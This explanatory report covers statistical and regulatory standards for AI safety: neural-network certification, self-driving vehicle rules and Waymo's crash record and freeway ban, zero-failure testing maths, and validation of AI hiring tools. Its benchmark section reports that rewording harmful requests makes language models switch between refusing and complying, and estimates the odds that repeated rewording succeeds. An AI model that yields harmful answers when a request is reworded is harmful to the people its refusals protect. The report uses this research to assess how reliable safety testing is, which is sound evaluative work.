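Under DO-178C, a programmer can point to the code that carries out each requirement. Nobody can do this for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights adjusted during training to fit examples. No identifiable group of weights implements "detect a pedestrian at night", and each weight affects many outputs. The requirement is also incomplete, because nobody can write down what every pedestrian looks like, so the training images have to supply the rest.

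Code coverage also becomes much less informative. The program that runs a neural network mostly repeats the same few arithmetic operations, so testing it on one image can run nearly every line of code and show almost nothing about how the network will handle the next image.

Researchers have mathematically proved properties of some small neural networks, including a 300-neuron network for aircraft collision avoidance, but according to Levy and Perl the computation becomes infeasible beyond a few thousand neurons. Levy and Perl instead propose certifying networks in two stages. A public authority would first set the acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies. A statistical test would then estimate whether the network meets that limit, without examining its weights.

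The division of labour is attractive because an accountable body would make the value judgement and engineers would only do the measuring. The test is less convincing because it covers only small changes. It takes inputs that the network has classified correctly, alters them slightly at random, and estimates how often the answer becomes wrong. It therefore doesn't cover larger differences, such as a closed motorway lane. On networks small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates were off by less than 1 percent. If that means one percentage point, the error could be up to ten million times aviation's limit for catastrophic failures.

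The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a substitute for tracing called learning assurance. The developer has to show that it controlled the learning process:

- It defines the conditions in which the model will operate and shows that the data cover them.
- It keeps the data for training and testing apart.
- It measures how well the model copes with new data.
- It checks that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one it trained.

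EASA set this out in a concept paper, whose second issue came out in March 2024. In November 2025, it opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Neither the concept paper nor the proposed specifications have the standing of DO-178C.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards from systems that work as designed but not well enough. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a provisional document that needs less agreement than a full ISO standard.

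For industry more generally, ISO and IEC were still drafting the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series in 2025, with requirements, guidance and examples for using AI in functions that protect people. The series follows a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which sorts AI into three groups: AI that existing functional safety standards can cover, AI that needs extra measures, and AI for which no adequate measures are known yet.

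One such measure is to put a simple conventional system in charge of safety. A neural network could steer a factory robot while an ordinary laser scanner cuts the power whenever a person comes within a metre. The scanner can meet a SIL, so the network doesn't have to. This works well where stopping is safe and the danger is easy to detect. But on a motorway, stopping a car in a live lane is dangerous, and recognising a hazard often takes the kind of AI that is hard to verify.

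### The safety case

Developers of self-driving vehicles therefore rely heavily on a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, specifies what the argument must cover. It requires an independent assessment but sets no maximum crash rate.

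A safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. Part of one might look like this:

1. **Claim:** the vehicle does not enter lanes that road workers have closed.
2. **Argument:** it detects cones and signs in time to stop, receives reports of planned closures, and asks a remote assistant when it is unsure.
3. **Evidence:** results from 10,000 simulated closures and 300 on a test track, and records of how quickly remote assistants answered.

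An assessor can then look for gaps, such as simulations that contain only upright cones or reports that leave out emergency repairs. UL 4600 also requires the developer to choose indicators that would reveal after launch that a claim is false. Here the indicator could be the number of times a vehicle enters a closed lane.

A safety case can handle hazards that don't fit into a single statistic, and it makes developers state their assumptions. But the people who write one usually want it to succeed. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, an official inquiry found that its safety case had missed the relevant dangers, partly because those preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An outside audit is a partial remedy. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025), from an American consumer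 group, asks whether competent independent auditors have audited and passed the safety case.

### Rules for automated driving

The main rules for automated driving use the human comparator, the idea of "unreasonable risk", or both:

| Rules | Standard | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, with safer roads overall | Act passed; detailed principles still in draft |
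| UN regulation on automated driving systems | No unreasonable risk; at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | Not yet in force |
| California | No unreasonable risk | New rules approved in April 2026 |
| US federal law | No minimum standard of driving; recalls for defects that pose an unreasonable risk | In force |

#### Great Britain

The Act requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, which ministers will use when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle. The UK government's June consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), contains a draft statement with ten principles. They describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic laws, anticipating hazards and responding to the emergency services. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final version to go to Parliament in 2027.

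The UK government considered a numerical target for self-driving vehicles, such as a percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. Early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one. Crash rates also differ between types of road, which makes a fair benchmark hard to find. Collision figures are only available after a vehicle has been on the road for a while, whereas examiners can test its behaviour beforehand.

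These are good reasons, but the draft assumes that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will also be as safe as careful drivers. A driving test, like an exam for doctors, reveals less about software than about a person, so examiners would have to test many abilities they take for granted in a learner, such as recognising a fallen traffic cone.

#### The UN regulation

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum approved its regulation in June 2026. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object by late January 2027, six months after the UN's notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026).

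Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible tests, a safety case and monitoring during use. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, Japan's representative said the drafts relied more on these requirements than on strict pass or fail criteria. The site also carries a proposed amendment to the official guidance, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under the amendment, manufacturers would explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver is, and no single approach would count as better than another.

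An earlier UN regulation, No. 157 on automated lane keeping, offers a more exact comparator. Its guidance includes a model driver who takes 0.75 seconds to start braking after recognising a danger, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 21 metres. An engineer can simulate a car cutting in and check whether the automated system avoids every crash that the model driver would avoid. But this covers only dangers in which quick braking matters. For other situations, manufacturers could choose comparators that suit their own systems, much as AI providers choose their own limit for acceptable risk. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more demanding benchmark for lane-keeping systems, a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

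#### The United States

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, without prior federal approval, against federal standards for features such as brakes and crash protection. The standards don't specify how well software must drive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if a defect poses an unreasonable risk. The agency may be moving towards more detailed expectations, since GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists an NHTSA document from October whose potential chapters include safety cases and work zones.

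California requires a permit to deploy autonomous vehicles. Under the *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* rules from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), a manufacturer must submit a "comprehensive description" of its safety case and describe the evidence for it. The description must cover subjects including AI safety and cybersecurity, and the DMV may consult outside experts. The manufacturer must also identify conditions in which its vehicles can't operate reliably, such as construction zones.

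California requires at least 100,000 test miles before a company can offer driverless car rides commercially, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026). Heavy trucks need a million. These minimums measure experience rather than performance, and 100,000 miles is far too few to measure a rate of fatal crashes. The manufacturer must also certify that the system poses no unreasonable risk, but Covington points out that the rules don't define that term.

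### California's freeway bar

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo taxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Around the same time, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a different freeway. On 11 November, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways.

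The California DMV told KQED that Waymo's cars were an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered places where people were working (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). Similar incidents on 18 May had already led to restrictions and corrective actions, which evidently hadn't solved the problem. The freeway ban will stay until Waymo shows that it has fixed it. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, and Chen (2026) reported a recall on 21 November in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

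In the study that the UK government cites, Waymo had 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The study ended in January 2025, before the company opened freeway rides to the public, so it provides little evidence about freeways. Even a good average on freeways could hide a much higher risk in particular places, such as near roadworks. In a hypothetical example, human drivers would injure 100 people over 100 million miles and a robotaxi fleet injures 20. One mile in 1,000 passes roadworks, where human drivers would injure 0.1 people on average. If 5 of the fleet's 20 injuries happen there, the fleet is 50 times as dangerous as human drivers to people near the roadworks, although it is still 80 percent safer overall.

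The DMV did not need to wait for those injuries. It knew that a specific failure had recurred after an attempted repair, and it restricted the cars only on the roads where that failure had caused concern. They could still drive in cities. The restriction may put some passengers at greater risk, because they will now take freeway trips with human drivers, who may crash more often. But that risk is easier to justify when Waymo can end the restriction by fixing a known fault.

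The argument over average safety might hardly come up under the British draft. One principle requires vehicles to obey temporary restrictions such as roadworks, and another to respond safely to the emergency services. The California incidents appear to conflict with both, whether or not anyone was hurt.

### Is "better than the average human" the right bar?

The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose that careful drivers crash once per million miles, and that impaired drivers, who account for 2 percent of all miles, crash 20 times as often. The average is then

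$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 20 = 1.38$$

crashes per million miles. A vehicle with 1.25 crashes would beat the average while being 25 percent more dangerous than a careful driver. The UK government prefers "careful and competent" for this reason.

A fleet average can also hide who bears the risk. A fleet could halve deaths among passengers and still kill more pedestrians than human drivers do. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents warned the UK government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can mask important differences. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* argues more generally for adding legal, regulatory and ethical considerations to the calculation of net risk. Human drivers can't excuse dangerous driving by pointing to other crashes they prevented, and companies probably shouldn't be able to either.

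Like a medical device, a fleet of cars can repeat one mistake in many places because every car may run the same program, as the three cars on Route 101 presumably did.

Defenders of the lower standard argue that waiting causes deaths. Suppose that human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in a country and that automated vehicles would kill 900 if they did all the driving. Delaying them for five years until they are twice as safe as humans would lead to 500 more deaths. The delay would have no safety benefit if the vehicles would have improved just as quickly in use. This argument is strong if the estimate of 900 is reliable. It is weaker at the start, when fleets are small, so a delay leads to few extra deaths and nobody knows the true rate. A few shocking failures could also turn the public against the technology and delay it for longer.

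Several respondents told the UK government that "careful and competent" was an unambitious standard for machines that never get tired, and a survey the government cites suggests that a higher standard could increase public support considerably. The government replied that nobody has defined a higher standard in measurable terms and that one stricter than the UN's could delay deployment. The concern about delay has some force, but the objection about measurability applies nearly as well to "careful and competent", which the government itself explains through a list of behaviours.

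The average seems most useful as a minimum for the whole fleet, with separate limits for particular dangers and groups of people. The British Act partly follows this approach. It aims for vehicles as safe as careful drivers and for safer roads overall, and the draft principles add that no group should face a disproportionate increase in risk. The principles don't specify how often a vehicle may violate them. Even careful drivers occasionally misread a lane closure, so allowing no violations would be stricter than the human standard.

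## How much evidence shows that a limit has been met?

A system that fails more often than its limit allows can still have a clean record by chance. One that fails on average once in 500 trials has an 82 percent chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure. The number of trials therefore has to be large enough to make a clean record unlikely for a system that exceeds the limit.

### The zero-failure formula

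Suppose that a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial, and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not change the chances in another. The probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who wants confidence $C$ chooses $n$ so that a system that fails at exactly the rate $p$ would have a clean record with probability $1-C$ at most:

$$(1-p)^n \leq 1-C$$

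Taking logarithms and dividing by $\ln(1-p)$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a limit of 1 in 1,000 and 95 percent confidence, the tester needs $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.999 = 2{,}994.2$ trials without a failure, which rounds up to 2,995. At the same confidence, the number is close to $3/p$ for any small limit $p$. Showing that aircraft meet aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would therefore take about 3 billion hours without one, which 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to complete.

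"95 percent confidence" means that a system at the limit would pass the test only 5 percent of the time. If 100 companies each submitted a system just above the limit, about five would pass. The 95 percent is not the chance that a particular system is below the limit.

The formula counts only trials in which the failure could happen, so X-rays without cancer do not count when testing how often the X-ray tool misses cancers. If 1 percent of X-rays show cancer, the provider would need about 299,500 X-rays from ordinary patients to collect 2,995 cancers. Testing a limit of one missed cancer in 10 takes far fewer X-rays, because 29 cancers flagged in a row are enough.

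### One failure, or ten groups

If the system fails once in 2,995 trials, the tester can claim only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 630. A test that allows one failure has to count both the chance of none and the chance of exactly one:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} \leq 1-C$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes 2,995 trials if no failures are allowed, 4,742 if one is allowed, and about 6,300 if two are. The tester has to set the number of trials before starting, because a company that can extend the test after every failure gets several chances to pass by luck.

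Zero-failure tests also reject many good systems. A system that fails on average once in 2,000 trials has half the failure rate allowed by a limit of 1 in 1,000, but it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. A longer test that allows a few failures costs more but is more likely to pass such a system.

A regulator might want the limit to hold separately in ten groups of patients. Dividing 2,995 clean trials equally among them leaves about 300 per group, enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 100 but not below 1 in 1,000. Showing that every group meets the 1-in-1,000 limit takes 2,995 clean trials per group, or 29,950 in total. A system that fails once in 10,000 trials in every group, a tenth of the permitted rate, would have only a 5 percent chance of passing all ten tests. In practice, the regulator would have to use much larger tests that allow some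 failures, or accept a looser limit for each group than for patients as a whole.

### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans died in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. By 2016, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

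That is the best case, in which nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to estimate its death rate to within 20 percent. They concluded that test drives alone could not show, before release, that the cars were safe enough. Injuries are far more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet matches that rate.

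It is much easier to show that a system is bad, and rejecting a very unsafe car does not take millions of miles of driving. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a test track. It had 6 of the 14 driving abilities they looked for and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

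### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
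| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The crash counts come from reports that companies must file with the federal road safety agency, and include crashes that were someone else's fault. The figures for human drivers come from police records and estimates of miles driven. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This weighting matters because human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in the San Francisco benchmark as in the Phoenix one.

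Waymo also raises the injury crash figure for human drivers because, by one federal estimate, drivers fail to report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. The share in these cities could be different, but even if drivers reported every injury crash, Waymo's cars would still have about 74 percent fewer than human drivers.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, dealt with the reporting problem differently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22 percent of 736 crashes met that test. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo had 68 percent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers. It also had 81 percent fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash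 less often than people* (2026). The analysis still relies on Waymo's own mileage and crash reports, but a different method gave nearly the same result for injuries.

The benchmark for Waymo's cars is the average driver, drunk or sober, in a car of any age. Newer cars are a tougher benchmark. Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than all cars and 90 percent fewer than recent models. Waymo has no comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

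#### What the miles show about deaths

Waymo's total is slightly short of 275 million miles, but its record includes at least one fatal crash. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing for a pedestrian, and another car then hit the fallen rider. Boing Boing (2025) reported the crash as fatal. The Waymo does not seem to have caused it, but the human death rate also includes people who died through no fault of their own, so leaving this crash out would bias the comparison. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to show that it matches the rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

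That rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo. It includes freeways, and it counts deaths per mile driven by all vehicles, whereas Waymo's record counts crashes per mile driven by Waymo's cars. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash per 200 miles of traffic, but each car has had one crash in 100 miles. Comparing the two kinds of rate therefore makes Waymo's fleet look worse than it is.

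Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it includes them with serious injuries. It had about 3 crashes in that combined category, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. This is encouraging, since whatever prevents serious injuries should usually prevent deaths too. Waymo also simulated its system in past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But replaying human crashes cannot reveal deadly mistakes that only a machine would make.

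*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) is therefore right about deaths, but its position has become hard to defend for injuries on the city streets where Waymo operates.

### Testing a model without looking inside

Counting failures on the road is slow, and people get hurt along the way. The two-stage certification that Levy and Perl propose would take place before release. Once a public authority has fixed the acceptable probability of failure, $\delta$, and the range of input changes, $\varepsilon$, the test of a network that recognises pedestrians works like this:

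1. Draw images of pedestrians at random and keep those that the network classifies correctly.
2. Make many randomly altered copies of each image, with no change larger than $\varepsilon$.
3. For each copy, record the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer.
4. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation and check again.
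5. Use the curve to calculate the probability that a wrong answer gets enough confidence to cause a failure.
6. Average this probability over all the images and add a margin for sampling error. The network passes if the total is no higher than $\delta$.

Levy and Perl illustrate the method with an automatic emergency braking system. They divide the permitted risk among glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the sensor, and weight each by how often it occurs:

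$$P_{total} \approx \sum_i \omega_i \, P(\text{failure} \mid \varepsilon_i) \leq \delta$$

Suppose that the limit is 1 in 1,000. Glare is present 10 percent of the time and causes failure in 0.4 percent of cases, scratches are present 1 percent of the time and cause failure in 2 percent, and noise is always present and causes failure in 0.03 percent. The total is 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.09 percent, just under the limit. (These figures are invented. Levy and Perl describe how the certification would proceed but report no measurements from a braking system.)

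#### Do the statistics work?

The limit in the braking example is aviation's one in a billion, and the test could hardly ever establish it. The margin in step 6 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over $n$ random samples is likely to fall below the true average. If $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error, the margin is

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

With a million images and 99 percent confidence, the margin is about 0.0015, or 1 in 660, so even a network with no failures could be certified only to that level. Reducing the margin to one in a billion would take about 2.3 billion billion images, whereas the zero-failure formula requires 4.6 billion clean trials. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bound is conservative and might reject systems that are safe enough, and with a limit of one in a billion and only a million images, it would reject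 every system.

The bell curve in step 5 causes the opposite problem. On that curve, a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average. A sample of a few thousand scores contains almost no scores beyond four, so the check in step 4 cannot show whether the curve is still accurate at six. If extreme scores are more common than the curve predicts, the test understates the risk.

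Sometimes the scores fail even the basic check. This often happens when researchers add random typing errors to a language model's input text. In one such experiment, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact answer, but the formal guarantee does not hold without a normal distribution. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of changes until the scores fit, or checking every possible input, which is feasible only for a small range. Narrowing the range may help a provider get a certificate, but the certificate would not cover all the typing errors users make.

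#### Beyond small changes

The test measures stability, which is only one part of accuracy. It starts from images that the network gets right, so it ignores the ones the network gets wrong. A network that misses one pedestrian in 10 could still have a perfect score on the other nine. Likewise, the loan model could give the same answer when an applicant's income changes by €10 and still be wrong about whether the applicant will repay.

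Levy and Perl propose a monitor that makes the car stop safely when conditions fall outside the range the authority chose. A monitor could probably recognise heavy snow, but an unusual arrangement of traffic cones is harder, because recognising that a scene is unfamiliar can be as difficult as interpreting it.

The first stage of the proposal is more valuable than the second. An authority could publish a failure limit and the conditions in which it applies, then let providers show that they meet the limit using any test that suits their system, including ordinary trials on new data.

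### When use differs from the test

All of these calculations assume that the test resembles use in certain ways, and it often doesn't.

#### Trials that are not independent

A camera that records 25 images per second produces 3,000 images in two minutes. If the system recognises a pedestrian in the first image, it will probably do so in the next, so the recording is closer to one independent trial than to 3,000.

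Medical data have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the X-ray tool misses none of 3,000 cancers, 100 from each of 30 hospitals. X-rays from one hospital resemble each other because they come from the same machines and similar patients. If the correlation between results within a hospital is 0.05, a common approximation divides the sample size by $1 + 99 \times 0.05 = 5.95$. The 3,000 cancers then provide as much evidence as about 504 independent ones, enough to show that the miss rate is below about 1 in 170 rather than 1 in 1,000. Adding hospitals would help more than adding X-rays from the same ones.

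#### Different inputs

A system can exceed its limit after release even though nothing in it has changed. Suppose that a car's pedestrian detector fails once in 10,000 encounters by day and once in 100 at night. If 5 percent of the test encounters happen at night, the overall rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0006$$

which is below a limit of 1 in 1,000. In a taxi service with 30 percent of its encounters at night, the rate is about 0.003, or three times the limit. A tester who knows the two rates can recalculate the total for any mix of day and night. But no recalculation helps with conditions that were absent from the test, such as freeways in Waymo's comparison.

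#### Failures that nobody notices

A trial in which the system fails still looks clean if nobody notices the failure. If reviewers notice only half of a system's failures, the tester needs 5,990 apparently clean trials instead of 2,995 to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. When the X-ray tool and the radiologist both miss a cancer, the patient counts as healthy until someone finds it. The loan model's wrongful refusals may never be discovered.

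Even counting crashes requires judgment. Teoh and colleagues accepted a classification if two of the three researchers agreed, and settled the rest by discussion. They think reading every report will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

#### A model that changes

Strictly speaking, a clean record is evidence only about the software version that produced it. Waymo combines the miles of all its software releases because dividing them would leave too few for each. According to Quartz (2026), the company had passed 220 million miles by March, so it drove roughly 50 million in three months. If the software changed every three months, each version would drive far enough to compare its injury crashes with those of human drivers, who would have nearly 190 over that distance, but not nearly far enough to compare deaths.

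Waymo's combined record also did not show that its cars had trouble with roadworks, a problem that had already led to a recall in June 2026 (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026).

Discarding all earlier evidence after every update would be too strict, because most updates leave most of the system's behaviour unchanged. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, makes a similar objection to Kalra and Paddock's calculation. It argues that developers take many precautions before a car drives anywhere, so the miles driven should be judged by how much they add to the confidence developers already had.

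Bayes' rule can combine earlier evidence with new test results. Suppose that, after an update, a developer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the system fails once in 100,000 trials and a 20 percent chance that it fails once in 500. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the chance that the system has the higher failure rate falls from 20 percent to 3 percent. A sceptical regulator who starts at 50 percent ends at 12 percent. This method needs fewer trials than the zero-failure formula, but the result depends on the starting probability, so the regulator has to examine the evidence for it.

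#### Benchmark scores

Benchmarks can violate several of these assumptions at once. They usually present each question in one fixed wording, while users phrase the same request in many different ways. Levy and Perl cite Stanovsky and colleagues (2025), who found that minor format changes that preserved the meaning of a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time.

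Suppose a model refuses all 1,000 harmful requests in a benchmark. The zero-failure formula then gives a compliance rate below about 1 in 330, but only for requests written in the benchmark's style. If the model complies with 5 percent of harmful requests worded differently, that rate is more than 16 times the bound. Adding 9,000 requests in the benchmark's style would lower the bound to about 1 in 3,300 and make the result even more misleading.

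Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that approval based on benchmarks will "falsely certify unsafe systems". This is a fair warning about benchmarks with fixed wording, but testers can reduce the problem by drawing requests at random from real conversations and varying the wording. They would still have to repeat the tests as users change how they write, and people who want a harmful answer will keep rewording a request until one version works. If each new wording had an independent 5 percent chance of success, someone who tried 20 would have a 64 percent chance of getting a harmful answer.

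## What standard applies when AI helps to decide on a job, a loan or insurance?

When an AI system makes a wrong decision about a job, a loan or an insurance policy, the usual harm is that the company turns away someone who would have done the job well, repaid the loan or made few claims. Few of these people learn of the mistake. The company doesn't learn of it either, because it has no results for anyone it rejected, so nobody can count these mistakes the way Waymo counts crashes.

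Efficacy here mostly means validity, or whether a score predicts what the company uses it to predict. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) applies this concept from the social sciences to predictive algorithms in general. No US federal agency has to approve a hiring tool or a credit model before a company uses it. Companies face indirect legal pressure to show validity, because employers may need the evidence to defend themselves against discrimination claims and bank supervisors want it to protect banks from losses.

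### Hiring

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to rules that look neutral. The company had required a high school education or a pass in an intelligence test, which excluded more Black applicants than white ones, and neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well. Lawyers call such an effect disparate impact, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. A case now has three steps:

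1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. The Guidelines explain how to measure and justify a disparate impact. They cover any selection procedure, including software that scores job applicants.

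#### The four-fifths ratio

Under the Guidelines, an employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the ratio is below four-fifths (0.80), the agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact. The last column below gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if sex had no effect on selection.

| Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | Probability of such a gap by chance |
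|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.70 | Under 2% |
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | 66% |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | Under 1 in a billion |

The first two employers fail, but chance could easily explain the gap at the smaller one. It would have passed, with a ratio of 0.83, if it had selected one more woman. The largest employer passes, although its gap is almost certainly not due to chance and leaves about 500 women without a place. Under the Guidelines, a low ratio may not count against an employer if the numbers are small, and a ratio above 0.80 may still count if the gap is statistically and practically significant. The four-fifths ratio is a rule of thumb for deciding which cases deserve attention, and it doesn't show whether a hiring tool is lawful.

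Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. If a hiring tool selects women at a much lower rate than men, the employer therefore cannot fix the gap by adding points to women's scores. It has to change the tool, replace it or justify it.

#### Validation

To justify a tool under the Guidelines, the employer has to validate it. There are three ways:

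- **Criterion-related validity:** data show that scores predict or correlate with important parts of the work. A company could compare salespeople's scores with their later sales.
- **Content validity:** the test is a representative sample of the job, such as a typing test for a typist.
- **Construct validity:** the test measures a characteristic, such as conscientiousness, that matters for doing the job well.

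Software that finds its own patterns in video interviews or CVs usually needs criterion-related validation, because what it measures rarely resembles the job. Suppose its scores have a correlation of 0.3 with later performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half of all applicants would do the job well and the employer hires the top fifth by score, about 67 percent of those hired will do well, compared with 50 percent under random hiring (assuming that scores and performance both follow bell curves). The tool improves hiring a lot, but about a third of the people hired will still not do the job well.

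The Guidelines require a validity study only if a selection tool has an adverse impact. A tool that picked applicants at random would be useless, but it would select every group at about the same rate, so the Guidelines would not require a study. Medical device law, by contrast, requires evidence of benefit whether or not a device affects some groups worse than others.

#### What the federal government has changed

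In April 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules as far as the law allowed. The most detailed legal argument for this policy came in June 2026 from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concluded that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions by race to avoid liability.

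The Office of Legal Counsel's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination. The Office also objects to the paperwork under the Guidelines, which list 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. The Office would presume that selection procedures are job-related and require the employer to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose.

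Former leaders of the federal employment agencies disagree. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue in their response that the Supreme Court has for years enforced the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact together without finding a conflict. They also point out that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined.

The complaint about paperwork is partly justified, especially for small employers. But the proposed replacement would remove most of the pressure federal law puts on employers to find out whether a hiring tool predicts anything. Even software that ranks CVs badly saves recruiters time, so an employer could call it convenient.

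The Guidelines are being withdrawn but were apparently still in effect in early December 2026. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC planned to rescind its part of them in November, effective January 2027, and that this would not change how other agencies apply them. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the plan went to the White House for review. The federal personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to the Guidelines from its own regulations.

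Related changes at the EEOC make disparities harder to challenge. In October the agency voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record, as Colvin reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026). In December it voted to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026).

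#### What remains

The 1991 statute is still law, and only Congress can repeal it. Rejected applicants can sue under it without the EEOC's support, and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not bind the courts. The Guidelines never bound the courts either, because the EEOC can issue binding Title VII regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. But judges have often relied on the Guidelines and may continue to use the same methods. In *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), the law firm Constangy therefore advises employers to keep monitoring their selection procedures for disparate impact.

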